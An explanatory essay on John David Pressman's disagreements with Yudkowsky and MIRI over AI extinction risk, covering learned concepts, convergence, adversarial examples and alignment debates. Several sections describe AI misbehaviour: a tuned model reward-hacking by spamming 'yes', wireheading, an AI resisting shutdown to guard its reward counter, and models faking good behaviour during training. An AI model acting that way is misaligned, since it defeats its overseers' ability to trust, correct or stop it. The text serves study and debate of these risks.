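# John David Pressman's arguments against Yudkowsky and MIRI on AI doom

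## Who Pressman is and what he argues against

John David Pressman is an AI researcher and essayist who posts as jdp on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Since at least 2023 he has disputed the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans using anything like present methods, it will pursue aims that are worthless by human standards and kill everyone in the process. Preventing this requires solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals that people would endorse. Pressman agrees that nobody has solved alignment, but he disputes most of MIRI's reasoning from that premise to near-certain extinction.

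### His work and the three main texts

Many of Pressman's opinions come from tuning language models himself. He built his own version of constitutional AI, a method in which one model judges another's outputs against written principles. The tuned model ended up writing "yes" over and over because the word raised its score. He later spent most of a project called weave-agent trying to prevent that sort of cheating in an agent that learns from rewards. In the comments under one of his posts, he described the general AI he expects as "MuZero but with LLMs". MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, uses a neural network to guide its search through possible sequences of moves. In Pressman's version, a language model supplies the knowledge and a search algorithm does the planning.

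Pressman has also written about a Wikipedia article on Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and about the letters he gets from people frightened by their conversations with ChatGPT. In *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to*, he discusses when developers can safely train a model against the tools they use to read its internal states.

Much of Pressman's case against MIRI is scattered through forum comments, and he has never written some of it down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that Pressman overstates his case and presents it in a "hostile and esoteric manner". Pressman rejected the charge, but said that he dislikes stating an intuition before he can state it rigorously. He also said that he could not yet explain in writing, even at length, what he thinks is wrong with Yudkowsky's "agent foundations",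 the theory of idealised agents behind much of MIRI's work.

Pressman makes most of his argument in three texts. The earliest is a long comment under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which Soares published on 25 October 2023. Soares complained that AI researchers had given up trying to understand minds and now simply train enormous networks. Pressman answered with the example of the Wright brothers, who tested gliders, found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, compiled their own data, and solved the problem of steering once they had a glider good enough to steer. Another commenter thought the analogy failed because the Wrights understood flight far better than anyone understands a language model.

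Pressman thinks his dispute with Soares comes down to how far anyone can trust a complex system without taking it apart and verifying the pieces. Soares recommends uploading human minds into computers as a safer route to the future, but Pressman pointed out that an uploaded or enhanced human brain would be just as hard to verify. Soares had conceded that uploading is "fraught with peril" but thinks its perils are easier to overcome.

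The second text is *JDP Reviews IABIED*, Pressman's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He rejects the book's thesis but accepts most of its individual statements. He wrote that a book review was too short to explain the disagreement, and later that year he explained much of it in a very long essay, *Varieties of Doom*.

### The case he is answering

Yudkowsky has openly despaired for some years. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). His reasoning fills hundreds of thousands of words but rests mainly on four steps.

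Yudkowsky's argument begins with the variety of possible minds. He holds that two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. In his view, to the extent that intelligence and kindness go together in people, it is because evolution produced both under particular conditions, such as life among kin, and not because intelligence itself produces kindness. Programs that search through moves already play chess and Go better than any human without any notion of kindness. So an AI will have human aims only if its builders put them there.

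Soares then argues that training will not put them there reliably. He expects powerful AIs to behave as if they care about outcomes, since developers want systems that can steer the world over long periods towards narrow results, such as a cure for cancer. He thinks the AIs will end up caring about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He compares this to human appetite. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people did not end up wanting whatever food would best spread their genes. They like ice cream, and prefer it frozen to melted. Soares says that good answers to moral questions mainly show that a model can predict what people would answer, which reveals little about what it pursues. He does not claim that an AI would misunderstand human wishes.

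The third step is the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new domains but its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky's explanation, in his 2022 list of "lethalities", is that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs about physics, but no comparable force corrects a goal that is slightly wrong. Soares adds that an AI able to overpower humanity has options it never had in the laboratory. He compares this to testing whether Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town, where the townspeople can still beat him up, as they could not if he controlled an army.

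Finally, Yudkowsky argues in his essay "Value Is Fragile" that a future missing even one essential part of human values would be worth almost nothing. He has written that he would have no objection to a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, so it is unfair to read the essay, as critics sometimes do, as a demand that the future look like the present. He wants there to be sentient beings who learn, choose freely, and lead enjoyable, varied lives that are about more than pleasant feelings. He fears a future without such beings, symbolised by the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns all available matter into something worthless because its goal contains nothing humans value.

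Pressman accepts the asymmetry behind the sharp left turn, and restates it in both the 2023 comment and the 2025 review. He argues mainly against the other three of the four steps. He thinks that networks trained on the same world learn similar and fairly human concepts, that training can turn those concepts into goals, and that a future can lose parts of what humans value and still be worth a great deal.

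### Pope and Belrose

Others had attacked the same steps before him. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* in March 2023 in reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 percent. He had seen the complaint that optimists rarely engage with the pessimists' specific arguments, and he set out to do so as an insider.

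Pope argues that the space of conceivable minds may be vast, but training reaches only a small region of it, because what a network learns depends more on its data than on the details of its design, and the data come largely from humans. He also argues that the ice cream example shows a learning process reinforcing exactly what it rewards. People come to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, and someone who got no reward from it would not acquire the taste. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they do not want. Pope grants that this is hard, because modern reward functions are often learned themselves and their makers do not know exactly what they reward. This is a large concession, because Soares's worry about odd correlates applies wherever the learned reward departs from the intended one.

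In November 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the open research group EleutherAI, went further in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. Their main argument is that an AI is a "white box", meaning that developers can inspect every number inside the network and adjust all of them directly in training. Parents and teachers can't do either with a child's brain, yet they usually manage to pass on their values. Pope and Belrose also argue that human values must be fairly easy to learn, since small children pick up the basics and language models grasp them well before becoming superhuman.

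Soares replied within days, admitting that he had only skimmed the argument. He objected that having a network's numbers is a long way from understanding what they do. In his October post, he explained why he did not expect that understanding to come in time. The knowledge that would let people aim an AI properly would also show them how to make it more capable, and he expected the gains in capability to come first. Soares's argument seems to me the better of the two on this point, since being able to adjust a network towards a higher score does not help when the score itself is in doubt. But it does not answer the comparison with children, who turn out tolerably well without anyone understanding their neurons. To answer that, one has to argue that children start with inborn human machinery that networks lack.

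Belrose and Pope's "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024) criticises the kind of reasoning that gives the argument from the vast space of possible minds much of its force. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined the argument that we should expect AIs to fake good behaviour during training, because far more possible goals would lead to faking than to sincere good behaviour. Belrose and Pope observed that the same reasoning would "prove" that neural networks cannot work. Nearly all functions that fit a set of training examples give rubbish on new ones, yet trained networks routinely do well on new examples, because training does not pick among the functions at random. Counting possible goals is therefore not enough to show that we should expect faking. Training might still favour either faking or sincere behaviour, and finding out which requires evidence about training.

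Pressman argues along similar lines. In his 2023 comment, he cites Pope's claim that making networks robust against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them) would make AI systems harder to correct. In the discussion of his review, he says that writers around MIRI treated gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, as more like evolution than it is. He also mocks the idea of a hidden schemer that cooperates during training until it can break out, calling it a "consequentialist homunculus", but he allows that deep learning can generalise in unexpected and dangerous ways.

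But Pressman finds this less reassuring than Pope and Belrose do. Under his review, he called the strangeness of AI minds "a total red herring" because they could be very like human minds and still be dangerous if they contained a superintelligent planner given a badly specified goal. He also doesn't want readers to group him with Janus, a pseudonymous writer on the psychology of language models. He says their reasons for optimism probably overlap only partly.

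### Why he gives no p(doom)

People in this debate often ask each other for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Pressman used to say 12 percent in private, with the caveat that "doom" was a nebulous word. In public he declines to give a number. He reports that some people call anyone above 10 percent a "doomer" because they think such a figure settles what one must do about AI. He counters that someone in 1900 could put the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20 percent without favouring a ban on every machine that emits carbon dioxide. That is a fair point, but the analogy has less force against Soares, who thinks humanity must get the decisive step right the first time. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, and people can change course while it does.

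His deeper objection is that the single number merges outcomes that differ in likelihood and in how bad they are. People then appear to agree about the future when they do not, and someone who loses an argument about one outcome simply moves the anxiety to the next. In *Varieties of Doom* he separates seven:

1. Existential ennui. Machines become better than people at everything people want from one another, company included, and humans have to live with their inferiority.
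2. "Not Getting Immortalist Luxury Gay Space Communism". AI arrives, but the hoped-for escape from ageing, death and scarcity does not.
3. Humans as cannon fodder. Wars with autonomous weapons kill people faster than falling birth rates replace them, and states find machines a better investment than citizens.
4. A successor species. AIs wipe out humanity and colonise the universe, but with minds and aims that we would recognise as valuable.
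5. The paperclip maximizer.
6. A recipe for ruin, the physicist Michael Nielsen's term for a discovery that can destroy a civilisation. Pressman thinks an engineered organism the likeliest kind.
7. "Large-finite damnation", in which AI torments people instead of killing them. He refuses to go into detail because he believes that spreading the idea makes it worse.

He thinks the most likely future is something like the third, which doesn't require superhuman intelligence and wouldn't necessarily mean extinction. Cars and tractors displaced horses a century ago, but the United States still had 6.7 million horses in 2023, a quarter of the peak of about 26.5 million around 1920.

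Pressman cares most about the distinction between the fourth and fifth outcomes, which he illustrates with a choice between two buttons. Button one stands for a thirty-year pause in AI, with a 15 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 percent of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. Button two stands for building AI, with a 10 percent chance that a successor species kills everyone and then makes a future 70 percent as good as ours would have been. Pressman presses button two. If a full human future counts as 1 and a ruined one as roughly 0, button one is worth 0.85 and button two is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

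He says he would switch to button one if the killer were a paperclip maximizer, but his own figures do not support the switch. Even if nothing of value remained after the takeover, button two would still be worth 0.90, and it kills fewer people on average. He must hold some further belief that he does not state, perhaps that a paperclip maximizer would also take the universe from anyone else who might have used it. The set-up also assigns the whole risk of nuclear war to the pause, as if a race to build AI would eliminate that risk.

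Pressman concedes more to Yudkowsky about the paperclip maximizer than Pope or Belrose would. He puts the chance that the first general AIs will be paperclip maximizers below 1 percent, but he calls such an AI "theoretically and rigorously imaginable". He argues that even if every large model ends up describing the world in the same way, a developer with enough hardware could still attach a powerful search algorithm to such a model and give the search a stupid goal.

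## Do neural networks learn human concepts?

Pressman's first claim is that neural networks learn concepts much like ours, and that these concepts hold up fairly well in unfamiliar conditions. He made this claim in a 2023 comment on Soares's post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, as part of his answer to how far anyone can trust a system they cannot take apart.

Soares's post gives little reason for trust. He thinks most complicated processes look "fascinating, complex, and kinda horrifying" from close up. Someone who reads the code of a program that seems to run smoothly finds decades of hacks, and the eye, which seems beautifully engineered, is installed backwards. He would want several rival teams who understood AI well enough to hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained networks do, and to predict strange failures before anyone came across them.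 Even a good theory could then fail under new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions, but anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at near light speed would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Pressman thinks Soares has generalised from the wrong examples. Bureaucracies fail largely because the people in them have conflicting aims, and he sees no reason to expect the same of a brain or a neural network. The vertebrate eye works despite its backwards retina because natural selection compensated for the flaw.

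Pressman's Wright brothers analogy reverses one he had heard from the other side. In the original, rival inventors fitted engines and crashed, while the Wrights worked out steering first, and AI developers should do the same. In Pressman's version, the better gliders came first. He then imagines an aviation theorist who dismisses the gliders as kites that can teach nobody anything about real aircraft, yet wants the government to regulate them immediately in case they become bombers. He finds this absurd, but the two opinions are compatible. Gunpowder was dangerous throughout the centuries when people made it without understanding combustion.

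In the thread, a defender of Soares compared modern AI to ancient cookery and medicine, which had useful rules of thumb but could seldom explain why a dish or cure worked. This seems a fair reply, because the Wrights could test parts and estimate how a whole aircraft would perform, while nobody can yet do this for a language model that is about to gain new capabilities. Another commenter thought Soares was asking for too much, since knowing that a network will generalise well may take far less understanding than rewriting it as a tidy, efficient machine. Pressman needs something like this to be true, because he has to show that networks are reliable as wholes. His main evidence in 2023 was that they tolerate damage.

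### Damage and repair

Pressman says that Soares thinks of a neural network as fragile like a Boeing 747, which stops working, perhaps in mid-air, if it loses a few parts. (The comparison is Pressman's own and does not appear in Soares's post.) Pressman thinks networks are sturdier than this because they are continuous. A network represents each input from its training as a point in a space of numbers, and the points in between also come to have meaning. The network therefore usually responds sensibly to an input that lies between two familiar ones.

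The best-known counterexample is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and this username had become a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models. When people asked GPT-3 to repeat it, the model produced unrelated words, evasions or insults. Pressman explains that the vocabulary came from an earlier version of the dataset, and that the text containing the username was gone by the time the model was trained. The model had never learned what the token meant, so the input was like random numbers to it. He calls this "a normal software error" and expects the number of such cases to be finite.

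That explains where the fault came from, but what happened next is less reassuring. Soares worries about how a network will behave when it gets an input unlike its training data. This was such an input, and the later layers did not repair it.

Pressman's stronger evidence is that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts make up for the loss without retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt and measured how far the score of the model's preferred answer fell. In the middle of the network, where the effect was greatest, later layers made up about 70 percent of the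 loss.

Pressman infers that networks work like an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can reconstruct damaged parts. Some of the compensation looks like that. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more. But some late layers normally push down the leading answer's score, and they push less when the answer has less support. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from this weaker push, which lets the score recover without reconstructing the missing information.

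Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several families of models and on ordinary text. They disabled single attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.3. The repairs were incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before. Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the network's numbers. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

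Pressman also cites copy suppression, which Rushing and Nanda mention as a partial explanation of an early case of self-repair. Some heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. If researchers disable the heads that do the copying, the suppressing heads do less and the score partly recovers, which is again closer to a side effect than to error correction.

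His last piece of evidence is that adding noise to a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) makes it "more performant in general". The result comes from NEFTune, a method Jain and colleagues published in 2023, which adds random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning but not when the model is in use. With NEFTune, the win rate of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters rose from about 30 percent to about 65 percent on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges its answers against those of a reference model. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. So the noise improved conversation, but "in general" is too strong, and the test did not involve unfamiliar situations.

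More recent work fits Pressman's view better. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, even in undamaged models. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The effect was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that each layer adds possible interpretations of the text and the next removes those that don't fit.

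This correction happens in ordinary use and is closer to what Pressman described than anything he cited in 2023. It isn't essential, since GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models work without it. It also doesn't show that a layer can recognise a mistake about something that never came up in training.

A more general problem with this evidence is that nobody in these experiments chose the damage for its effect. A system that survives random damage may still fail when someone picks the damage to break it. Pressman expects advanced AI to contain a powerful search, and a search for whatever scores best on some concept of "happiness" is more like deliberate damage than random damage. He restates this danger himself in *Varieties of Doom* as part of the case for the paperclip maximizer: the deeper the search, the more it exploits incidental features of the way its goal is represented.

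### Convergence between models

By 2025 Pressman was relying more on the hypothesis of convergent representations, that large models trained on the same world come to represent it in similar ways. He uses it against Yudkowsky's argument from the vast space of possible minds. He says networks share most of what they learn and differ mainly in their final layers, which adapt this shared knowledge to a particular task. This would explain why retraining only the last layer of an older image classifier often gave good results on a new task.

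His main evidence is a method of translating between the embeddings of different models, published by Jha and colleagues in 2025. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a passage, with similar passages getting similar lists. Two models usually give the same passage quite different lists. The system learns to translate between them without being given both models' lists for the same passage. It maps both sets of lists into a shared space and back out again, and learns to produce translations that look like real output from the other model and to recover the original list after a round trip. This can only work if the two models arrange their passages in much the same pattern.

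A commenter on Pressman's essay objected that the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters and were trained with something like 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing power than a leading language model. The translations had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.92 with the real embeddings, and the commenter suspected that a good deal was lost. The objection about scale is weaker than it looks, because under Pressman's hypothesis larger models should converge more. The objection about lost information is fair, because a translation that is right about most things could still be wrong about the details of a concept like consent, and those details would matter if an AI were pursuing it as a goal.

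The result also shows that the models resemble each other, which is not quite the same as resembling us. Pressman credits the similarity to "data describing the same material universe", but people wrote the descriptions in text data. That supports the claim that language models learn human concepts, but it is less relevant to a system that learned mainly from physics simulations or from games against itself.

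The same commenter objected that models do not converge in personality. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had written that if the company repeats its reinforcement learning with the same data and a different random seed, the model ends up with a slightly different personality. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards.) Pressman replied that this stage works differently from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own outputs, so early accidents reinforce themselves and training easily gets stuck.

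This answer is probably right, but it weakens his argument, because it means that models converge in the stage that teaches them about the world and less so in the stage that does most to shape how they act. Others in the thread pointed out that the second stage is growing. One said that xAI had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in Grok 4. They concluded that convergence may be weaker evidence about future systems than about today's.

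### Adversarial examples

Neural networks are easy to fool, which is odd if they have human concepts. Adding a faint pattern of noise to a picture of an apple can make an image classifier call it a dog, a mistake no person would make. Critics have taken these adversarial examples as proof that the network never had anything like our concept of an apple.

Pressman replies that better training makes the mistakes more human. He cites *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry and colleagues searched for the small change to each training image that would most confuse the network, then trained the network on the altered image. He says that when a network learns to read handwritten digits this way, the changes that fool it make one digit look like another. On a standard set of small photographs, though, Madry and colleagues' network was right only about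 46 percent of the time under strong attack.

He puts more weight on *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Their classifier takes in an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a pretrained network. They also applied the idea to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Altering noise until CLIP scores it as a match for a caption usually produces more noise, but their method produced recognisable pictures. Pressman concludes that the network already contained human-like features.

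The pictures are striking, but the defence failed. Later in 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the method had mostly hidden the network's weak points from standard attacks. Attacks designed for the method cut the network's accuracy to a small fraction of what Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported. Anyone who searched well enough could still find the weaknesses, as a capable planner would.

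A commenter under *Varieties of Doom* objected instead that ordinary vision models have enough in common with human vision to be useful and to cope with noise, but that a little deliberate optimisation brings out features that are not human at all. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got human-looking results by forcing the network to give consistent answers for sharp and blurred versions of the same picture. The most reasonable reading of this evidence seems to be that machine and human vision may converge, but only if the designers impose the right extra condition. This is a weaker claim than Pressman wanted, but still a useful one, because designers can look for such conditions. Nobody knows what the equivalent condition would be for a concept like fairness.

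Pressman does have simpler evidence that networks learn many human concepts. When someone changes a few words in a request to an image generator, the picture changes to match, which could hardly happen if the system did not represent what the words meant. He makes the same point about constitutional AI, where abstract words such as "freedom" are enough to steer training.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

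Yudkowsky no longer says that everything inside an AI will be alien. In his 2022 list of lethalities, he called GPT-3's thoughts "incredibly alien". In a forum comment two years later, he said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours best when they are used to predict the natural world, less well when they are about possible actions, and least well when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

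Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". People have this concept because thinking takes effort. An AI might not have anything like effort, and so might have no reason to sort ideas this way. It might instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If he is right, Pressman's evidence about apples and handwritten digits concerns the easy cases.

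One commenter asked whether two people would have the same problem, since their brains also differ. Another answered that human brains share a design, so the mismatch is small except in unusual cases, such as a person who does not experience suffering. That makes the problem a matter of degree, and nobody in the exchange could say how much difference is too much.

A better reply is that an AI has a good reason to learn our reflective concepts even if it has no other use for them, because they help it predict us. A commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is much easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a model will better predict what people write about their values if it has some idea of what they are trying to express. This argument suits language models especially well, because they are pretrained to predict human writing.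 The same commenter granted that such a concept need not be connected to what the AI itself wants. Pressman grants this too, asking "But so what?" after he sets out his evidence for convergence.

### The argument over Bostrom

Pressman thinks it matters that AIs learn human concepts early, and he tried to explain why in a sentence that caused a long quarrel. In a list of predictions he thinks have failed, he wrote that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent, contrary to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these worries to a wide audience. As proof, Pressman quoted a passage about an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by putting electrodes in their brains. But the passage includes the words "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant."

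Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the quotation means the opposite of what Pressman claimed. In Bostrom's story, the AI understands perfectly well but pursues the wrong goal. Pressman first responded somewhat irritably with a thirteen-step argument. Then, writing as JDP, he went through his sentence phrase by phrase, and his questioner finally conceded that it had "the shape of an argument".

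Pressman argues that pretraining has reversed the order of events Bostrom expected. Bostrom imagined a programmer who has to define happiness in code before the AI exists, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. In 2014 nobody had any idea how to write such a definition. The AI would work out what happiness really is only later, when it was already too powerful for anyone to change its goal. According to Pressman, developers can now have a network with a good concept of happiness while it is still weak, and can use that concept to specify a goal for a stronger system.

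Habryka was right about the passage, which is a poor one to quote for this purpose. But Pressman has a point about the book as a whole, because Bostrom does present translating human concepts into code as an enormous obstacle, and that obstacle has become much smaller. Bostrom called his problem "value loading", though, and a machine can contain the right concept without adopting it as a goal. Critics in the thread added that nobody knows how to extract the exact concept from a network, and that the versions in today's networks might not hold up under a powerful optimiser.

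Pressman accepts much of this. He says he doesn't believe in "alignment by default", and that anyone who simply trains an AI to score well against a network's concept of something good "will definitely get bad results". He claims only that a problem that once looked impossible even in principle is now "merely tricky".

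## Does understanding human values make an AI act on them?

Pressman's second claim is that training can turn a concept a network already has into a goal it acts on. His main evidence in 2023 was constitutional AI, in which one model grades another's responses against a written principle and developers use the grades as the reward for reinforcement learning. The trained model tends to follow the principle, even one as abstract as respect for people's freedom. Nobody defined freedom in code, so the meaning must have come from the grading model. Pressman calls this very strong evidence that language models understand such words.

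It is good evidence about the grader, but Soares's doubts are about the model being tuned. He had written that minds grown by training "don't care about what you train them to care about". Pressman quoted the passage and answered that he simply didn't believe it. The tuned model's good behaviour can't show who is right, because a model that wanted to respect freedom and one that wanted high grades would act alike as long as respecting freedom earned high grades.

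### Understanding without caring

Pressman expected the retort "It understands but it doesn't care!" and thinks the people who make it switch between two claims. He accepts the first, that deep learning can generalise dangerously. The second is the story of an AI that schemes in secret, for which he knows of no evidence beyond speculation. He complains that people credit this AI with nearly magical powers, such as controlling how training changes its own network. A commenter pointed out that most alignment researchers already think an AI is unlikely to have that kind of control.

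Yudkowsky's version of the retort doesn't assume that the AI is scheming. He wrote that building something into an AI's preferences is a different task from building it into the AI's predictions. For example, a detective can predict what a murderer will do without wanting to do it.

A commenter had challenged Yudkowsky on this point, asking how he could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them, and what people would expect to see if it did share them. A second commenter answered that nobody knows, and that this is the problem. This commenter argued that humans have always lived with other humans in power over them, so we know from experience that most people care about each other, even if we can't explain why, but we have no such experience with AI. A third commenter replied that anyone who started worrying because of confident predictions about hidden goals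 should worry less after finding that nobody can support those predictions.

That seems right, but it makes only one scenario less likely. Pressman's two claims don't cover the case Soares described, in which a model has no secret plan but has learned to pursue something a little different from what its trainers meant. Another commenter proposed avoiding the difficulty with an AI that wants to satisfy human values and knows it doesn't fully understand them, because such an AI will be keen to learn and will accept correction. This is true, but it assumes that someone has already given the AI that goal.

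### The yes-spammer

Pressman had already seen a model learn the wrong thing in his own constitutional AI project. An evaluator answered a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, and the model being tuned earned more reward the more likely the evaluator was to answer yes. The evaluator chose its answer by predicting the next word, and a language model is more likely to predict a word that has just appeared. Any text containing "yes" therefore scored better, whatever its merits.

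The model first became slightly more agreeable. Then it began every sentence with "yes" or another affirmation, then put several affirmations in each sentence, and eventually wrote nothing else.

Developers normally guard against this kind of collapse by penalising the tuned model for drifting away from the base model, the version they started with. Training then tries to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ base model)

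where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the two models write. For each word, take the probability that the tuned model gave it, divide by the probability that the base model gave it, and take the natural logarithm. Add these up over the text and average over the texts that the tuned model produces. The result is in units called nats.

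An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty failed. Suppose the tuned model is certain to write "yes" next. If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 1 percent, the word adds ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, to the penalty. But the base model's probability depends on the text so far, including every earlier "yes", so it rises after a few repetitions. Once it reaches 90 percent, another "yes" adds only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. If β, which scales the penalty, is 0.1 and each "yes" adds 0.05 to the reward, the first "yes" loses more to the penalty (0.46) than it gains, while a later one loses only 0.01. A hundred in a row would add about 460 nats if the base model's probability stayed at 1 percent, but only about 18 if it went from 1 percent to 10, then 50, then 90 and stayed there.

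The model can find the easy reward gradually. It sometimes writes "yes" twice by accident, gets rewarded for it, and becomes a little more likely to repeat the word. Pressman notes that the base model's estimate isn't entirely unreasonable, since someone on the internet who has just written "yes" five times probably will write it a sixth time.

This is a good example of what Soares predicted, a model that ends up pursuing a weird and specific correlate of its training signal. It also weakens the argument from constitutional AI, because the evaluator could understand the question and still give rubbish a high grade. This failure was easy to spot, but a reward that favoured text that only sounded fair or well researched would be much harder to catch.

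### Four remedies

Pressman ranked four remedies from worst to best as a worked example of how to judge whether to trust a fix for a complex system.

The usual fix is to stop training before the collapse. He rejects this because the model degrades gradually, so stopping early still leaves a model that the bad reward has shaped.

Pressman and his collaborators had more success with blending, which takes a weighted average of the parameters of the tuned and base networks. This undid more of the damage than of the useful training. He thinks blending is probably fine for most current models, but it means building a misaligned model and repairing it afterwards, which he says obviously won't work with a superintelligence.

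His third proposal changes how the penalty measures drift. The base model and the tuned model would each write their own text, another model would turn each text into an embedding, and the penalty would depend on the distance between the two embeddings. The base model would never receive the tuned model's string of yeses as input, so earlier yeses could not lead it to assign a high probability to later ones. But this method doubles the amount of text to generate at each step and gives a noisy measurement.

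For the fourth, he replaced the evaluator with an embedding of the objective and rewarded the model for writing text with a similar embedding. He found this 70 to 80 percent as good as the evaluator. When it failed, it failed predictably, with the model collapsing into text that matched the target too closely. He then suggested identifying which steps had helped in successful attempts and rewarding those steps as well as the outcome. A model trained this way would come to value the process, and a string of yeses would score badly because it skips the process. Pressman thinks people acquire values in a similar way. In his account, the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays experiences backwards during sleep and credits the steps that led to a reward.

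The idea is attractive, but the order of the list is a problem for him. Early stopping was common practice and blending had worked in his own tests, but he had only proposed the new penalty and had tried only the first half of the fourth remedy. The learned values also depend on which attempts the model learns from. If some successful attempts involved cheating, training will reinforce the steps that led to it.

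### The easy button

In *Varieties of Doom*, Pressman draws on his weave-agent project to describe how serious a problem reward hacking is, where models learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. He says many hacks begin as unthinking tics, and a developer who removes a tic early keeps it from developing into deliberate cheating. He compares this to a baby gate, which works only until the child learns to climb. If cheating is the easiest way to get the reward, "a sufficiently smart planner is going to press the easy button".

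Taken far enough, this becomes wireheading. The reward counter has to exist somewhere in the physical world, and breaking into it will almost always be easier than doing a hard task. An AI that had done so might not become passive, because it would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or taking the counter back. In *jdp's Shortform*, Pressman, writing as jdp, gives the example of a robot trained to push a ball into a goal, which could instead hack its own webcam to show an imaginary ball going in.

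Pressman concludes that no solution can rely on keeping a superintelligence away from its reward. It must choose not to take the reward, knowing that it could. The only working example he knows of is how people treat heroin. Most people understand that heroin would feel wonderful, and they don't take it. Some feel disgust at the thought of the needle. Evolution can't have prepared them for heroin, so they must have learned this aversion.

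To teach a network something similar, he would give it tasks with deliberate loopholes and known right answers, and punish it for using the loopholes. He would add texts about the harm reward hacking does, and might alter the network's internal representations to make it averse to cheating. In the later essay, he also wants the agent to write its own checks for each stage of a long plan. It would begin with tasks whose results are easy to verify, so that it learns early that fooling itself at one stage ruins the rest of the plan. A commenter suggested starting while the network is small and setting new traps each time it grows, before it is clever enough to hide what it has learned.

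The heroin analogy is flawed because heroin ruins other things people care about, whereas an AI that had seized its reward counter and could defend it would have nothing to regret unless it already cared about something besides reward. Pressman plans to instil those other concerns before the AI can find a way to seize the counter. This may be possible, but he hasn't shown that the concerns would survive in a powerful planner. Another weakness is that traps punish only the cheating that developers catch. A model that cheats undetected gets at least as much reward as an honest one.

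Pressman finds it hopeful that reward hacking has turned up so early. In the best case, he says, nobody could build a capable general agent without first solving it thoroughly. In the worst case, developers could get by with partial fixes until the agent was superintelligent, and the sharp left turn would follow. He thinks the best case is likely enough to give an 80 percent chance that the first true generalist agents won't wirehead. He later multiplies this figure with others to estimate whether AI successors would be worth anything.

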